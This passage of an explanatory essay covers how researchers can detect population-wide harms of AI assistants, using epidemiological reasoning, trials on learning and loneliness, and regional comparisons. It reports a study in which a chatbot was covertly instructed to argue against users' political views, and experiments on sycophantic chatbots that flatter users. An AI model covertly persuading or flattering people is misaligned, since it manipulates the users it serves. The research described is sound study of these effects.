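# Detecting population-wide harms from AI assistants when almost everyone is exposed

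## Why comparing users with non-users stops working

AI assistants are general-purpose chat systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Doubao. The same technology also writes the summaries that now appear above many search results. People use assistants to look things up, write, do their jobs and, less often, talk about their troubles. Researchers who want to know whether this harms people's skills, beliefs or mental health usually begin with a user comparison, which measures the difference between users and non-users at one point in time. Epidemiologists, who study what causes disease in populations, learned much of what they know about tobacco from comparisons of this kind.

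Comparing users with non-users requires a group without exposure, but people can be exposed to assistants through other people and institutions without using them. A pupil who has never opened a chatbot may have a teacher who stopped assigning take-home essays because of chatbots. If that pupil's writing gets worse as a result, the comparison counts the harm as part of the non-user baseline and so underestimates the harm from assistants.

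### Causes that are everywhere

Epidemiologists faced this problem long before AI. Two of their standard study designs depend on differences in exposure. Case-control studies compare the histories of sick and healthy people to find what differs, and cohort studies follow people with different exposures over time and count who falls ill. Geoffrey Rose (1985) argued in *Sick individuals and sick populations* that when everyone in a population has the same exposure, both designs miss the cause and find only markers of susceptibility, meaning whatever makes some people more vulnerable than others. He wrote that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, the studies would lead doctors to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

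Rose also gave a real example, from drinking water. Everyone in Scotland drinks soft water, and Scottish towns show no relation between the softness of their supply and deaths from heart disease. Across the United Kingdom, where water varies much more, there is a strong relation. Rose said only that soft water might harm the heart, but a study confined to Scotland could not have raised that possibility.

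Neil Pearce's *Epidemiology in a Changing World* (2010) considers a case closer to that of AI assistants, in which a common exposure becomes nearly universal. In his hypothetical population of 10,000 people, half smoke at the first date and 90% smoke at the second. At both dates, 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers get lung cancer, so smoking multiplies the risk by ten. The share of cases due to smoking rises from 82% to 89%. But the share of the variation in lung cancer explained by smoking, a common measure of importance, falls from 8.4% to 2.0%, so smoking looks about four times less important by that measure even though it causes more disease.

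The share of individual variation explained can also mislead with real data. In a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in lung cancer deaths, although 95% of those who died were smokers (Michael Marmot, *Economic and social determinants of disease*, 2001).

Pearce also corrected a view that many readers had taken from Rose, who wrote as if a population's disease rate and its individual cases could have different causes. Pearce answered that where everyone smokes, smoking causes both the rate and the individual cases, but not the *variation* between people. His clearest example is phenylketonuria, a disease that requires both a particular gene and a diet containing the amino acid phenylalanine. Nearly everyone eats such a diet, so the disease looks entirely genetic, yet doctors prevent it by changing the diet.

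Pearce was fairly hopeful about dealing with this problem. A study can still find the tenfold risk as long as some non-smokers remain, and he worried more that nobody would think to look for such an ordinary cause. His hope depends on the smoking example's assumption that a person's risk comes from their own cigarettes. The equivalent assumption may well be false for assistants, and then comparing users with non-users will give the wrong answer even if the population is split evenly between them.

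### The effect that cancels out

A small model makes the difficulty exact, and the later sections return to it:

Y = α + βX + γX̄

Y is a person's outcome, such as their score on an unaided test (one taken without an assistant). X is 1 if the person uses assistants and 0 if not. X̄ is the share of people around them who use assistants, and α is the average score in a world without assistants. The personal effect, β, is how much a person's own use changes their score. The shared effect, γ, is how much universal use would change the scores of users and non-users alike.

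Now take invented numbers: α = 100 points, β = −2 and γ = −5.

| Share who use assistants | Users' average | Non-users' average | Gap | Everyone's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 50% | 95.5 | 97.5 | −2 | 96.5 |
| 90% | 93.5 | 95.5 | −2 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 93 | – | – | 93 |

The full effect of universal use is β + γ, a loss of 7 points. Comparing users with non-users shows a loss of only 2 points at every stage, because users score α + β + γX̄ and non-users score α + γX̄, so subtracting removes γX̄ along with α. More data from the same population at the same date would not help. X̄ is constant within that data, so we cannot distinguish a shared effect of −4.5 points from a population that was always 4.5 points worse at the test.

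The two effects can also have opposite signs. Assistants might teach their users a little while schools cut back on writing practice for everyone. If γ stays at −5 and β is +1, then at 90% use, users average 96.5 and non-users 95.5. A researcher comparing the two groups would correctly report that users do better, even though the population average has fallen by 3.6 points.

Vaccine research has handled this structure for decades. A vaccine protects the person who receives it and, by slowing transmission, also protects unvaccinated neighbours. *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* gives the usual definitions for two populations, one partly vaccinated and one not vaccinated at all. The direct effect compares vaccinated with unvaccinated people in the first population. The indirect effect compares unvaccinated people in the first population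 with those in the second. The total effect compares vaccinated people in the first population with people in the second, and *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* sets out formally how it splits into a direct part and an indirect part. The direct, indirect and total effects correspond to β, γX̄ and their sum. As *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains, estimating the indirect or total effect requires studying several populations, because the unit of inference is then the population rather than the person.

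The model is crude. It treats use as all or nothing, and it assumes that one's own use has the same effect however many others use assistants, whereas the vaccine definitions let the direct effect change with coverage. It also doesn't specify whether "the people around them" are a class, a firm or a country. If users tend to live among users, comparing them with non-users gives β plus γ times the difference in the share of users around them, rather than β alone. With the first set of numbers, users whose circle is 80% users and non-users whose circle is 60% users would differ by −2 + (−5 × 0.2) = −3 points, which is neither the personal effect nor the full one.

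Spillover occurs when one person's exposure affects someone in the comparison group. Here, assistant use affects non-users too, so they are a poor guide to what a world without assistants would be like.

### Fewer non-users, less information

Suppose β is all a researcher wants. As use spreads, even β becomes harder to measure. In a random sample of n people, of whom a share p are users, with scores that have the same standard deviation σ in both groups, the variance of the gap between the two averages is

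σ²/(np) + σ²/(n(1 − p)) = σ²/(np(1 − p)).

For a sample of fixed size, the variance of the estimated gap between users and non-users is inversely proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the population who are users. This product is largest, at 0.25, when half the population are users, and falls to 0.0475 when 95% are, so the same precision then takes 5.3 times as many people. The last column below gives the sample needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations (SD), the usual unit for the spread of scores, at the conventional 5% significance threshold.

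| Share who are users | p(1 − p) | Sample needed, relative to 50% | People needed to detect 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 3,100 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 | 8,700 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 5.3 | 16,500 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 | 79,000 |

A researcher can partly get around this problem by screening for non-users and building two equal groups, which brings the number of full interviews back to about 3,100. But if only 5% of the population are non-users, finding 1,570 of them means contacting about 31,000 people, and the non-users found this way will be unusual people.

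Published work already shows this loss of precision. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* surveyed 952 people, of whom 846 had used generative AI and 106 never had. Users scored 0.85 points higher than non-users on a scale of distress from psychosis-like experiences. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.61 points lower to 4.31 points higher, so the data are consistent with a modest benefit, no difference, or a harm of about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the 952 people had been split evenly between users and non-users, the interval would have been over a third narrower.

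When there are too few never-users, researchers tend to compare heavy users with light ones. In the same survey, the 113 people who used generative AI several times a day or more averaged 21.75 on the distress scale, against 12.71 for those who used it less. That gap is far too large to be chance, but its cause is much less clear, because people choose how much they use an assistant, and distress may be one of their reasons.

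### Who chooses to use an assistant

The largest study of this kind so far, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, January 2026), analysed an internet survey of 20,847 adults from every US state, carried out in April and May 2025. Respondents reported how often they used AI and filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale that runs from 0 to 27. About 10% used AI daily or more. More than half had never used it, so there were still many non-users to compare with users.

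Daily users averaged 7.4 on the scale and everyone else 6.3. After adjustment for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and urban or rural residence, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher (about 0.16 SD) than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. Daily users had roughly 30% higher odds of scoring 10 or more, the level at which clinicians typically consider referral. Accounting for social media use did not substantially change the results. Personal use was associated with more symptoms, but use for work or school was not.

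The survey cannot show whether fewer people would be depressed if fewer used AI. Perlis and colleagues say their results are equally consistent with depression leading people to use AI, or with neither causing the other. The pattern for personal use could equally come from chatting with an assistant harming people or from people who feel low turning to a chatbot for company. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* that one in ten US adults, and one in five of those under 30, use chatbots for emotional support.

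A difference of three percentage points in daily use between depressed people and everyone else can produce the whole association. Suppose 2,500 of 10,000 adults have at least moderate depressive symptoms, and the assistant has no effect on mood. If 13% of the depressed group and 10% of the rest use it daily, then 30% of daily users are depressed, compared with 24% of other adults. The real survey's raw figures, 32% and 26%, show the same six-point gap.

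A third factor, which statisticians call a confounder, may also influence both use and mood, and so create a false association between them or hide a real one. Daily users in the survey were younger, richer and better educated than other respondents. Younger people tend to have more depressive symptoms and richer people fewer, so these differences shift the raw gap in opposite directions. The researchers had measured all three factors and could adjust for them. They had not measured earlier psychiatric diagnoses, which they name as a confounder they could not exclude.

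Associations like this also differ between populations. Among the Chinese university students in *Beyond Frequency*, overall frequency of use was unrelated to depressive symptoms. Average frequency in that sample was 4.27 on a five-point scale, so there were few light users for comparison. Students who used AI to search for information reported slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for chat or companionship reported slightly more. This split by purpose resembles the American one, and here too students' moods may affect what they use AI for.

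Even without selection bias, comparing users with non-users would miss the shared effect. If Perlis and colleagues had assigned AI use by lottery within the same population, they would have learned β for depression. Any change in mood that assistants cause in everyone, for instance by reducing conversation between friends, would have been present in both groups and cancelled out of the comparison.

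### Exposure without use

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, April 2026) applies a distinction from air pollution research to AI. Ambient exposure is the concentration of a pollutant in the shared air, while personal exposure is the amount one person breathes in, which depends on where they go and what they do there. For AI, personal exposure means deliberate use, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient exposure covers AI that affects people regardless of their choices, as when an algorithm ranks their news, a hospital's software sets their place in the emergency queue or an insurer's system judges their claim. The paper stresses that people who do not use AI may still be exposed to it.

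Personal exposure is the X of the model. Ambient exposure resembles X̄ but is broader, because it includes ranking and scoring systems that are not assistants and that institutions ran for years before ChatGPT. Parikh and colleagues concede that the two can be hard to separate in practice. Someone who scrolls through health posts selected by an algorithm is making a choice and receiving ambient exposure at the same time. They also note that an assistant adapts to each person, so "daily use" of one product can amount to a different treatment for every user.

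A survey that asks about one source of exposure and misses another can make a harm look larger or smaller than it is. *The riddle of shiftwork and disturbed chronobiology* (Erren, Lewis and Morfeld, 2020) shows this with the 1950 data that helped to establish the link between smoking and lung cancer. In a simplified version of the full data, people who smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day had 2.25 times the odds of lung cancer of those who smoked fewer. The paper then supposes that the original researchers had asked only about smoking at work. If everyone smoked half their cigarettes there, the odds ratio rises to 2.44. If most of the lung cancer patients had cut down at work because they were already unwell, it falls to 0.59, which makes heavy smoking appear protective, although the interval around that figure is wide. A questionnaire that asks about chatbots but leaves out AI search summaries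 can mislead in the same way.

### How close to universal

Estimates of AI assistant use in the US vary considerably with the survey question and the panel. Parikh and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 1,163 adults in which 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults ever use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. An April poll by Ipsos (2026) and the research group Epoch AI put past-week use of an AI service at 50%. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) put past-week use at 65% in May, up from 52% in early 2025. The May figure for weekly use is 16 points higher than the February figure for any use. Three months of growth cannot explain that, so we can't be confident that any of these estimates is accurate to within ten points.

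It is clearer that AI use is spreading. NORC, which runs the AmeriSpeak survey panel, found that the share of adults who had never used AI in their personal lives fell from about half in April 2025 to 38% in November. People are also using AI more often. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August.

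Many of the remaining people are exposed to AI through search. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found in August 2026 that 77% of adults come across AI summaries at least sometimes. Another 4% said they never do, and a further 4% do not use search engines. Together, those last two groups fell from 13% of adults to about 8% in a year. If they are the comparison group, p(1 − p) fell by about a third.

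How much precision a comparison of users with non-users loses depends on what counts as exposure. If only chatbot use counts, about half of American adults are exposed. The comparison is most precise at around that share and will become less precise as use grows. If any contact with an AI assistant counts, almost no one is left in the comparison group.

Non-users are also becoming less like users. According to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT*, 33% of adults under 30 and 4% of those aged 65 or over had used ChatGPT in 2023. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 19%, widening the gap from 29 points to 42. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of upper-income adults used chatbots, compared with 41% of lower-income adults. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, and about seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Comparing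 users with non-users therefore largely means comparing people of different ages, incomes and temperaments.

Researchers therefore need variation in exposure that doesn't come from personal choice. In a natural experiment, something outside the researcher's control, such as a ban or an outage, gives some people or places access and not others. If it affects only one region, researchers can compare the change in outcomes there with the change in an unaffected region, a method called difference-in-differences. If they have only area averages, they can check whether places with more use have worse outcomes. Parikh and colleagues expect natural experiments whenever a company changes its safety filters or a government passes a law on AI. They also note that a single model update can alter the exposure of millions of people wherever they live. Researchers can use the date of such an update, but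 they have no unaffected region for comparison.

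## What experiments on individuals predict for a population

Random assignment is the simplest way to make exposure to an assistant independent of personal choice. If researchers toss a coin to decide who gets one, the two groups start out alike, on average, in mood, income, temperament and everything else, including traits nobody measured. Any later difference between the groups is due either to chance or to the assistant.

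Experiments on a few hundred people can show which harms are plausible, in which direction and roughly how large, but not what has happened to a whole country. Anyone looking for a harm in national figures needs this information first, because a drop of half a standard deviation in pupils' maths scores would be hard to miss, while a drop of a fiftieth of a standard deviation would take a study designed to find it.

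### Practice and unaided skill

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on practising maths with a chatbot. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils worked through practice problems and sat a closed-book exam on similar problems. Some classes practised with their books and notes, some with a plain chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, and some with a version that had the correct solutions and gave hints rather than answers.

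On the practice problems, pupils with the plain chat scored 48% higher than pupils with books, and pupils with the hints scored 127% higher. On the exam, the plain-chat group scored 17% lower than the book group, while the hint group did about as well as the book group. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the book group averaged 0.321 out of 1 on the exam and the plain-chat group scored 0.054 less, or about 0.2 standard deviations.

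The loss probably came mainly from pupils copying answers, right or wrong, instead of practising. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" GPT-4 got the answer right only 51% of the time, but its errors don't seem to be the main cause of the loss. Bastani and colleagues matched each exam question to a practice problem, and pupils did not do clearly worse on the questions where GPT-4 had tended to get the logic of the matching problem wrong.

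Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar loss among American adults after a session of ten to fifteen minutes. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments and randomly assigned some of them to have GPT-5 in a sidebar. It was preloaded with the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". After 5 to 12 problems, the researchers removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone.

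| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group / control | Difference | Skipped: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 SD | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 SD | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 SD | 8% / 1% |

The first row probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group could meet that threshold by having GPT-5 do the work, so weak participants stayed in the AI group but were dropped from the other. In the second experiment, they used an unaided pretest to decide whom to drop, and the gap shrank by more than half. The difference in skipping in that experiment could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that people solve fewer problems is stronger than the evidence that they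 give up sooner. Pay also did not depend on right answers, and someone who had just watched GPT-5 solve eleven fraction problems may have seen little reason to work on three more.

An experiment in Argentina, in which pay did depend on performance, found no such loss. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults to diagnose a business problem and write to their boss about it, with or without GPT-4.1. On the unaided questions that followed, the AI group did no worse than the control group, and less educated people in the AI group did 0.17 SD better than less educated people in the control group. However, those questions were about the same business problem, so they tested whether people had taken in the work they did with the assistant, whereas Liu and colleagues set new problems.

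Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI raised students' test scores. They gave 211 undergraduates at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. One group could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o already open, while the control group had the web and the library. On a test immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 6.7 percentage points (0.27 SD) more than the control group's 56.3%. On a longer test a week later, when neither group had AI, the gap was 5.1 points, which was also 0.27 SD because scores were less spread out. The researchers roughly estimate that cheating may explain up to about a third of the immediate gain, since more of the AI group broke the rules on the first test.

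This result is not unusual. Contractor and Reyes compared their estimates with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments, and the average effect on learning was a gain of 0.18 SD. The losses tended to come from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner. This fits a programming trial described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), in which access to AI left people with a poorer understanding of an unfamiliar code library. It also fits the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), where people's later unaided skill was more closely tied to how much of the reasoning they had done themselves than to how often they had asked for help.

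This explanation is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from people who chose how to use the assistant. Contractor and Reyes used chat logs to sort the AI users into those who worked with ChatGPT and those who had it do the work. A week later, those who worked with it were 0.29 SD ahead of the control group and those who had it do the work were 0.19 SD ahead, but neither figure is clearly different from zero. The Turkish trial provides stronger evidence because classes were randomly assigned to get either answers or hints.

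### Two weeks without an assistant

Experiments that give people AI assistants are running short of participants who don't already have one. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead asked 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one, assigned at random. The control group gave them up for one day to make the two groups' experience of the study more alike and to discourage people from dropping out.

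Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the fourteen-day group (p = 0.028). That group also reported more in-person contact and social support, but emotional state, general well-being and hours worked did not detectably change. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so the finding is not about AI companions. Zhao and colleagues think people had been asking an assistant for things they would otherwise have asked a friend or colleague for. About 8% of the fourteen-day group's written comments described turning to other people instead, and 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

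Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD, but only 442 people answered that survey. Drop-out was already uneven in the main study, where 14% of the fourteen-day group and 26% of the one-day group missed the final survey. If the people who left the one-day group were its less lonely members, part of the effect is an artefact of drop-out. Zhao and colleagues reweighted their data to allow for this and got similar estimates. They could not hide group assignment from participants, which matters because loneliness was self-reported.

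### Persuasion in ordinary use

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured how a chatbot affects political beliefs both in daily use and when it openly tries to persuade someone. The researchers built a chatbot platform, gave registered voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to experimental groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot was instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else used the unmodified chatbot, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

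Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 SD, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD. Expressed as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts are about 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7) and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had picked a topic with many chances to raise it and, after five slow weeks, added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose earlier chats had offered more such chances had over twice as many persuasive conversations but were no more persuaded. Passing remarks are also weak arguments, and the sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the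 open one.

### What people would have done instead

Some of these results seem to contradict each other, and much of the conflict comes from using different comparison groups. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin argues that whether chatbot use harms someone depends on what that person would have done otherwise. Changing the comparison can therefore change whether the measured effect is harmful or beneficial, as well as its size.

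He illustrates this with an experiment on loneliness. Fifteen minutes of talking to GPT-3 made people less lonely, and so did fifteen minutes with an anonymous stranger online. Watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts did not. The chatbot therefore helped compared with YouTube but made no difference compared with the stranger. The experiment did not include a comparison with spending time with a friend. These results are compatible with what Zhao and colleagues found, because the people in their study replaced the assistant with whatever was available, which for some of them was other people.

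Tappin makes a similar point about an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree. People who discussed a personal quarrel with a flattering chatbot came away more convinced that they were right than people whose chatbot didn't flatter. In one version, the non-flattering chatbot had instructions to treat the user's conduct as morally unacceptable. That comparison isolates the effect of flattery well, but it doesn't show whether people would be better off confiding in a spouse, who may well flatter more than the chatbot does.

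In the learning trials, the Turkish control group worked through exercises that their own teachers had designed to prepare them for the exam, while the American undergraduates without AI had to learn a technical subject by searching the web on their own. Students may well learn more from a chatbot than from an unguided web search, but less than from a good set of exercises. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports a trial with more than 6,000 American middle-school pupils and a third kind of control group, which practised maths on a research-based teaching program without the AI.

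Tappin thinks the correct comparison for judging what assistants do to society is whatever people would really have been doing otherwise. He adds that wide adoption also changes what that would be, since the friend you would have called may be busy with their own chatbot. If so, the personal effect β depends on how many other people use assistants, which the simple model of personal and shared effects leaves out.

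### From a trial to a population

To carry a trial result over to a population, researchers can multiply three numbers:

population effect = effect per user × share who use assistants in that way × persistence

Persistence is the lasting effect of ordinary use divided by the effect measured in the trial. It is below 1 if the effect fades and above 1 if the effects of repeated use accumulate. The table applies the formula to a loss of 0.2 SD, roughly the loss measured in both the Turkish exam and the second fractions experiment.

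| Share who use assistants in that way | A tenth of the loss lasts | All of it lasts | Repeated use triples it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.005 SD | −0.05 SD | −0.15 SD |
| 50% | −0.01 SD | −0.10 SD | −0.30 SD |
| 90% | −0.018 SD | −0.18 SD | −0.54 SD |

The trials measured the effect per user but did little to constrain the other two numbers, so their results are compatible with every cell in the table. The largest value in the table is about a hundred times the smallest.

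The relevant share is smaller than the share of people who use assistants, because it counts only those who hand over work they would otherwise have learned from. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. Contractor and Reyes reported an equivalent figure of 32% for their AI users. Neither figure was measured in ordinary life, where people have deadlines and are not being observed.

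There is even less evidence on how long the effects last. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes and say they don't know whether the loss lasts for hours or days. Contractor and Reyes found that 76% of the gain in percentage points remained after a week. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that presented social media favourably shifted opinion by 0.168 SD immediately, and 0.101 SD of that shift, or 60%, remained three weeks later. These figures describe how the effect of a single dose fades. None of these researchers measured the most important quantity, which is the effect that builds up over a year of daily use.

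Gains and losses can also cancel out in a population average. Suppose that users who have the assistant do their practice for them lose 0.2 SD, and users who have it explain things gain 0.3 SD. If 60% of users are in the first group, the average effect is (0.6 × −0.2) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0. A national test average would not change, even though most users had got worse.

The persuasion experiment offers a rare chance to check the multiplication, because Velez and colleagues measured the final effect as well as the factors. One open conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD. The covert instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. With the 60% persistence from the side experiment, the formula predicts 0.36 × 0.51 × 0.60 = 0.11 SD. The actual effect was 0.034 SD, less than a third of that. The prediction was too high because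 the formula assumes that an encounter in daily life has as much effect as one in a trial. I expect the same error wherever people use an assistant more intensely in a trial than they do at home.

The predicted rise in loneliness across the population is very small. About a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, according to the Pew survey described earlier. If daily use makes each of them 0.10 SD lonelier, the population average rises by 0.025 SD.

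### What the multiplication leaves out

These trials measure only the personal effect, because the shared effect γ cancels out, just as it does when researchers compare users with non-users. When Zhao's participants gave up ChatGPT, their friends and colleagues kept it. If everyone had stopped together, more people might have had time to talk, and loneliness might have fallen further. Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes, so their estimate includes the effects classmates had on one another during the sessions. It doesn't include the effects of any changes to the curriculum, the exam or the teachers' habits, because those stayed the same.

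Contractor and Reyes warn against treating the gain they found as a forecast, because students in both groups spent about the same time on the task, in a room with little else to do. Outside the experiment, many students use AI to save time, and how much they learn overall depends on how they use that time. Over 80% of students at the college already used AI, so both groups had also learned to study where AI use was common. By contrast, a study of Chinese secondary pupils in their ordinary schooling linked AI use to higher homework marks but lower exam marks, though it did not assign AI at random.

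The trials are also short. The longest ran for eight weeks, and the skill experiments lasted a few minutes or a few sessions. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, quotes Alp Sungu, one of the researchers behind the Turkish trial, as saying that much more work is needed on long-term learning. Dolan also notes that chatbots were still a novelty when the pupils used them.

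The model tested in a trial is usually out of date by the time the trial is published. The Turkish data come from 2023, and today's assistants would not get half of a school's practice problems wrong. Greater accuracy may not help much, however. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the correct solutions and still found a loss, as one would expect if the problem is missed practice. A more accurate assistant also gives people less reason to check its work. The model matters more clearly for persuasion. In a separate test of single conversations, Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5.

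A habitual user who gives up an assistant is not in the same position as someone who never had one. If two years of use had weakened people's ability to write a clear letter, and two weeks without an assistant did not restore it, a deactivation study would find no difference between its groups because both would have lost the skill. A careless reader would conclude that assistants do not harm writing. Deactivation can also have effects of its own, such as the inconvenience of changing a routine or the satisfaction of keeping a resolution. Zhao and colleagues found larger falls in loneliness among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but no link with the time they spent on it each day. They suggest that assistants become part of people's routines over time. Early adopters may also differ from people who started later.

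Who takes part also matters. Everyone in that study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which rules out people who felt they couldn't manage without it. Among those in the fourteen-day group who finished, 81% kept to the rules. The software blocked assistants in one browser and could detect ChatGPT messages from any device, but the researchers relied on participants to admit using other assistants on their phones.

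People in control groups also use AI assistants when told not to, and this will get worse as assistants are added to more products. Contractor and Reyes had two proctors in each room, and detection software still classified 12.8% of the control group's essay text as AI-written, though some of that is probably false alarms. Participants in online trials are unsupervised. The difference a trial measures between its groups is the effect per user multiplied by the difference in use, so if 88% of the AI group and 30% of the controls use an assistant, a true effect of 0.20 SD is measured as 0.12 SD. The Turkish trial had less of this problem than most because its control classes had no devices.

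### Why trials still come first

Large surveys of real users would not reliably fill these gaps, because they can confuse the effect of an assistant with differences between the people who choose to use it and those who don't. The second fractions experiment shows how large that error can be. In its AI group, the 12% of people who said they had not used the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, while those who had used it solved 68%, a difference of 21 points. But the random comparison with the control group puts the effect on users at only about 7 points (the 6-point gap between the groups, divided by the 88% who used the assistant). The other 14 points or so reflect who chose to use it. This split is rough because there were only 37 non-users.

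Adjusting for ability would not have removed this bias, because users' and non-users' pretest scores did not differ significantly. The groups differed in some way the pretest had not measured, perhaps in how much they cared about doing the problems themselves. A survey of 20,000 people would have had the same bias, with a narrower confidence interval. Random assignment removes the bias even when no one knows its source.

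A trial could in principle measure the shared effect too, if researchers randomly gave some whole schools or towns access to assistants and withheld it from others, as they do with vaccines. Schools can withhold access for an hour of lessons, but doing so for a whole town is nearly impossible. Anyone with a phone can open an assistant, and only a government or the company that runs the service can shut it off for everyone at once.

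## Comparing regions that gained or lost access at different dates

Companies often launch a product in some countries before others, and governments occasionally ban one. For a few weeks or months, populations then differ in their access to an assistant for reasons unrelated to individual traits such as loneliness or a dislike of homework. Comparing these populations captures the shared effect γ, which comparisons within one population miss because everyone in a region is exposed to that region's level of use.

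### Subtracting one change from another

Difference-in-differences takes the change over time in a region where assistants arrived and subtracts the change over the same period in a region without them. Simply comparing the two regions after assistants arrived would mislead if they were different to begin with, as would comparing one region before and after if anything else changed in the meantime.

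This example reuses the earlier invented effects on an unaided test, β = −2 and γ = −5 points. Assistants become officially available in a region called North, where 60% of people start using them. They aren't officially available in South, but 10% of people there use them anyway. South started 4 points behind North, and a harder exam lowers scores in both regions by 1 point.

| | Before | After | Change |
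|---|---|---|---|
| North (use rises from 0% to 60%) | 100 | 94.8 | −5.2 |
| South (use rises from 0% to 10%) | 96 | 94.3 | −1.7 |
| North minus South | 4 | 0.5 | −3.5 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is −3.5 points. Comparing only the final scores could make assistants look harmless, because North finished half a point ahead. If we looked only at North's scores, we would also blame assistants for the effect of the harder exam.

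The model shows what that number means. A region's average score is

Ȳ = a + d + (β + γ)X̄

where a is whatever is permanently different about the region, d is whatever has happened to both regions by that date, and X̄ is the share of users, as before. Subtracting "before" from "after" removes a, and subtracting South's change from North's removes d. This leaves

(β + γ) × (rise in use in North − rise in use in South) = −7 × (0.6 − 0.1) = −3.5.

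Dividing by the 0.5 difference in use gives −7, the effect of universal use. But this requires a measure of use in both regions, which most of the studies below don't have.

The calculation also relies on d being the same in both regions. This is the parallel trends assumption, which says that North and South would have changed by the same amount without assistants. If North's schools had been declining by an extra point anyway, the estimate would be −4.5, and the table would not show the mistake. Researchers can't test the assumption directly, because they can't observe how North would have changed without assistants. They can check whether the two regions moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable.

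Some effects also cross borders. Suppose that 2 of the 5 shared points come from a publisher that rewrites its textbooks because of assistants and sells the same books in both regions. South loses those points too, so they cancel out of the comparison. The estimate becomes (−2 − 3) × 0.5 = −2.5, and dividing by the difference in use gives −5 instead of −7. A regional comparison recovers the personal effect plus the part of the shared effect that stays within the region. Effects that work through classmates, friends and local employers mostly stay within the region, while effects that work through the internet, such as forums filling up with AI-written answers, mostly spread beyond it.

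### Facebook's spread across American colleges

The model study for a mental-health harm is about Facebook. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, the company admitted American colleges one after another, and users needed an email address from an admitted college to join. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) assembled the launch dates for 775 colleges, most of them from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which used to list the most recently admitted colleges. They matched these dates to more than 430,000 responses to a health survey that colleges gave their students between 2000 and 2008.

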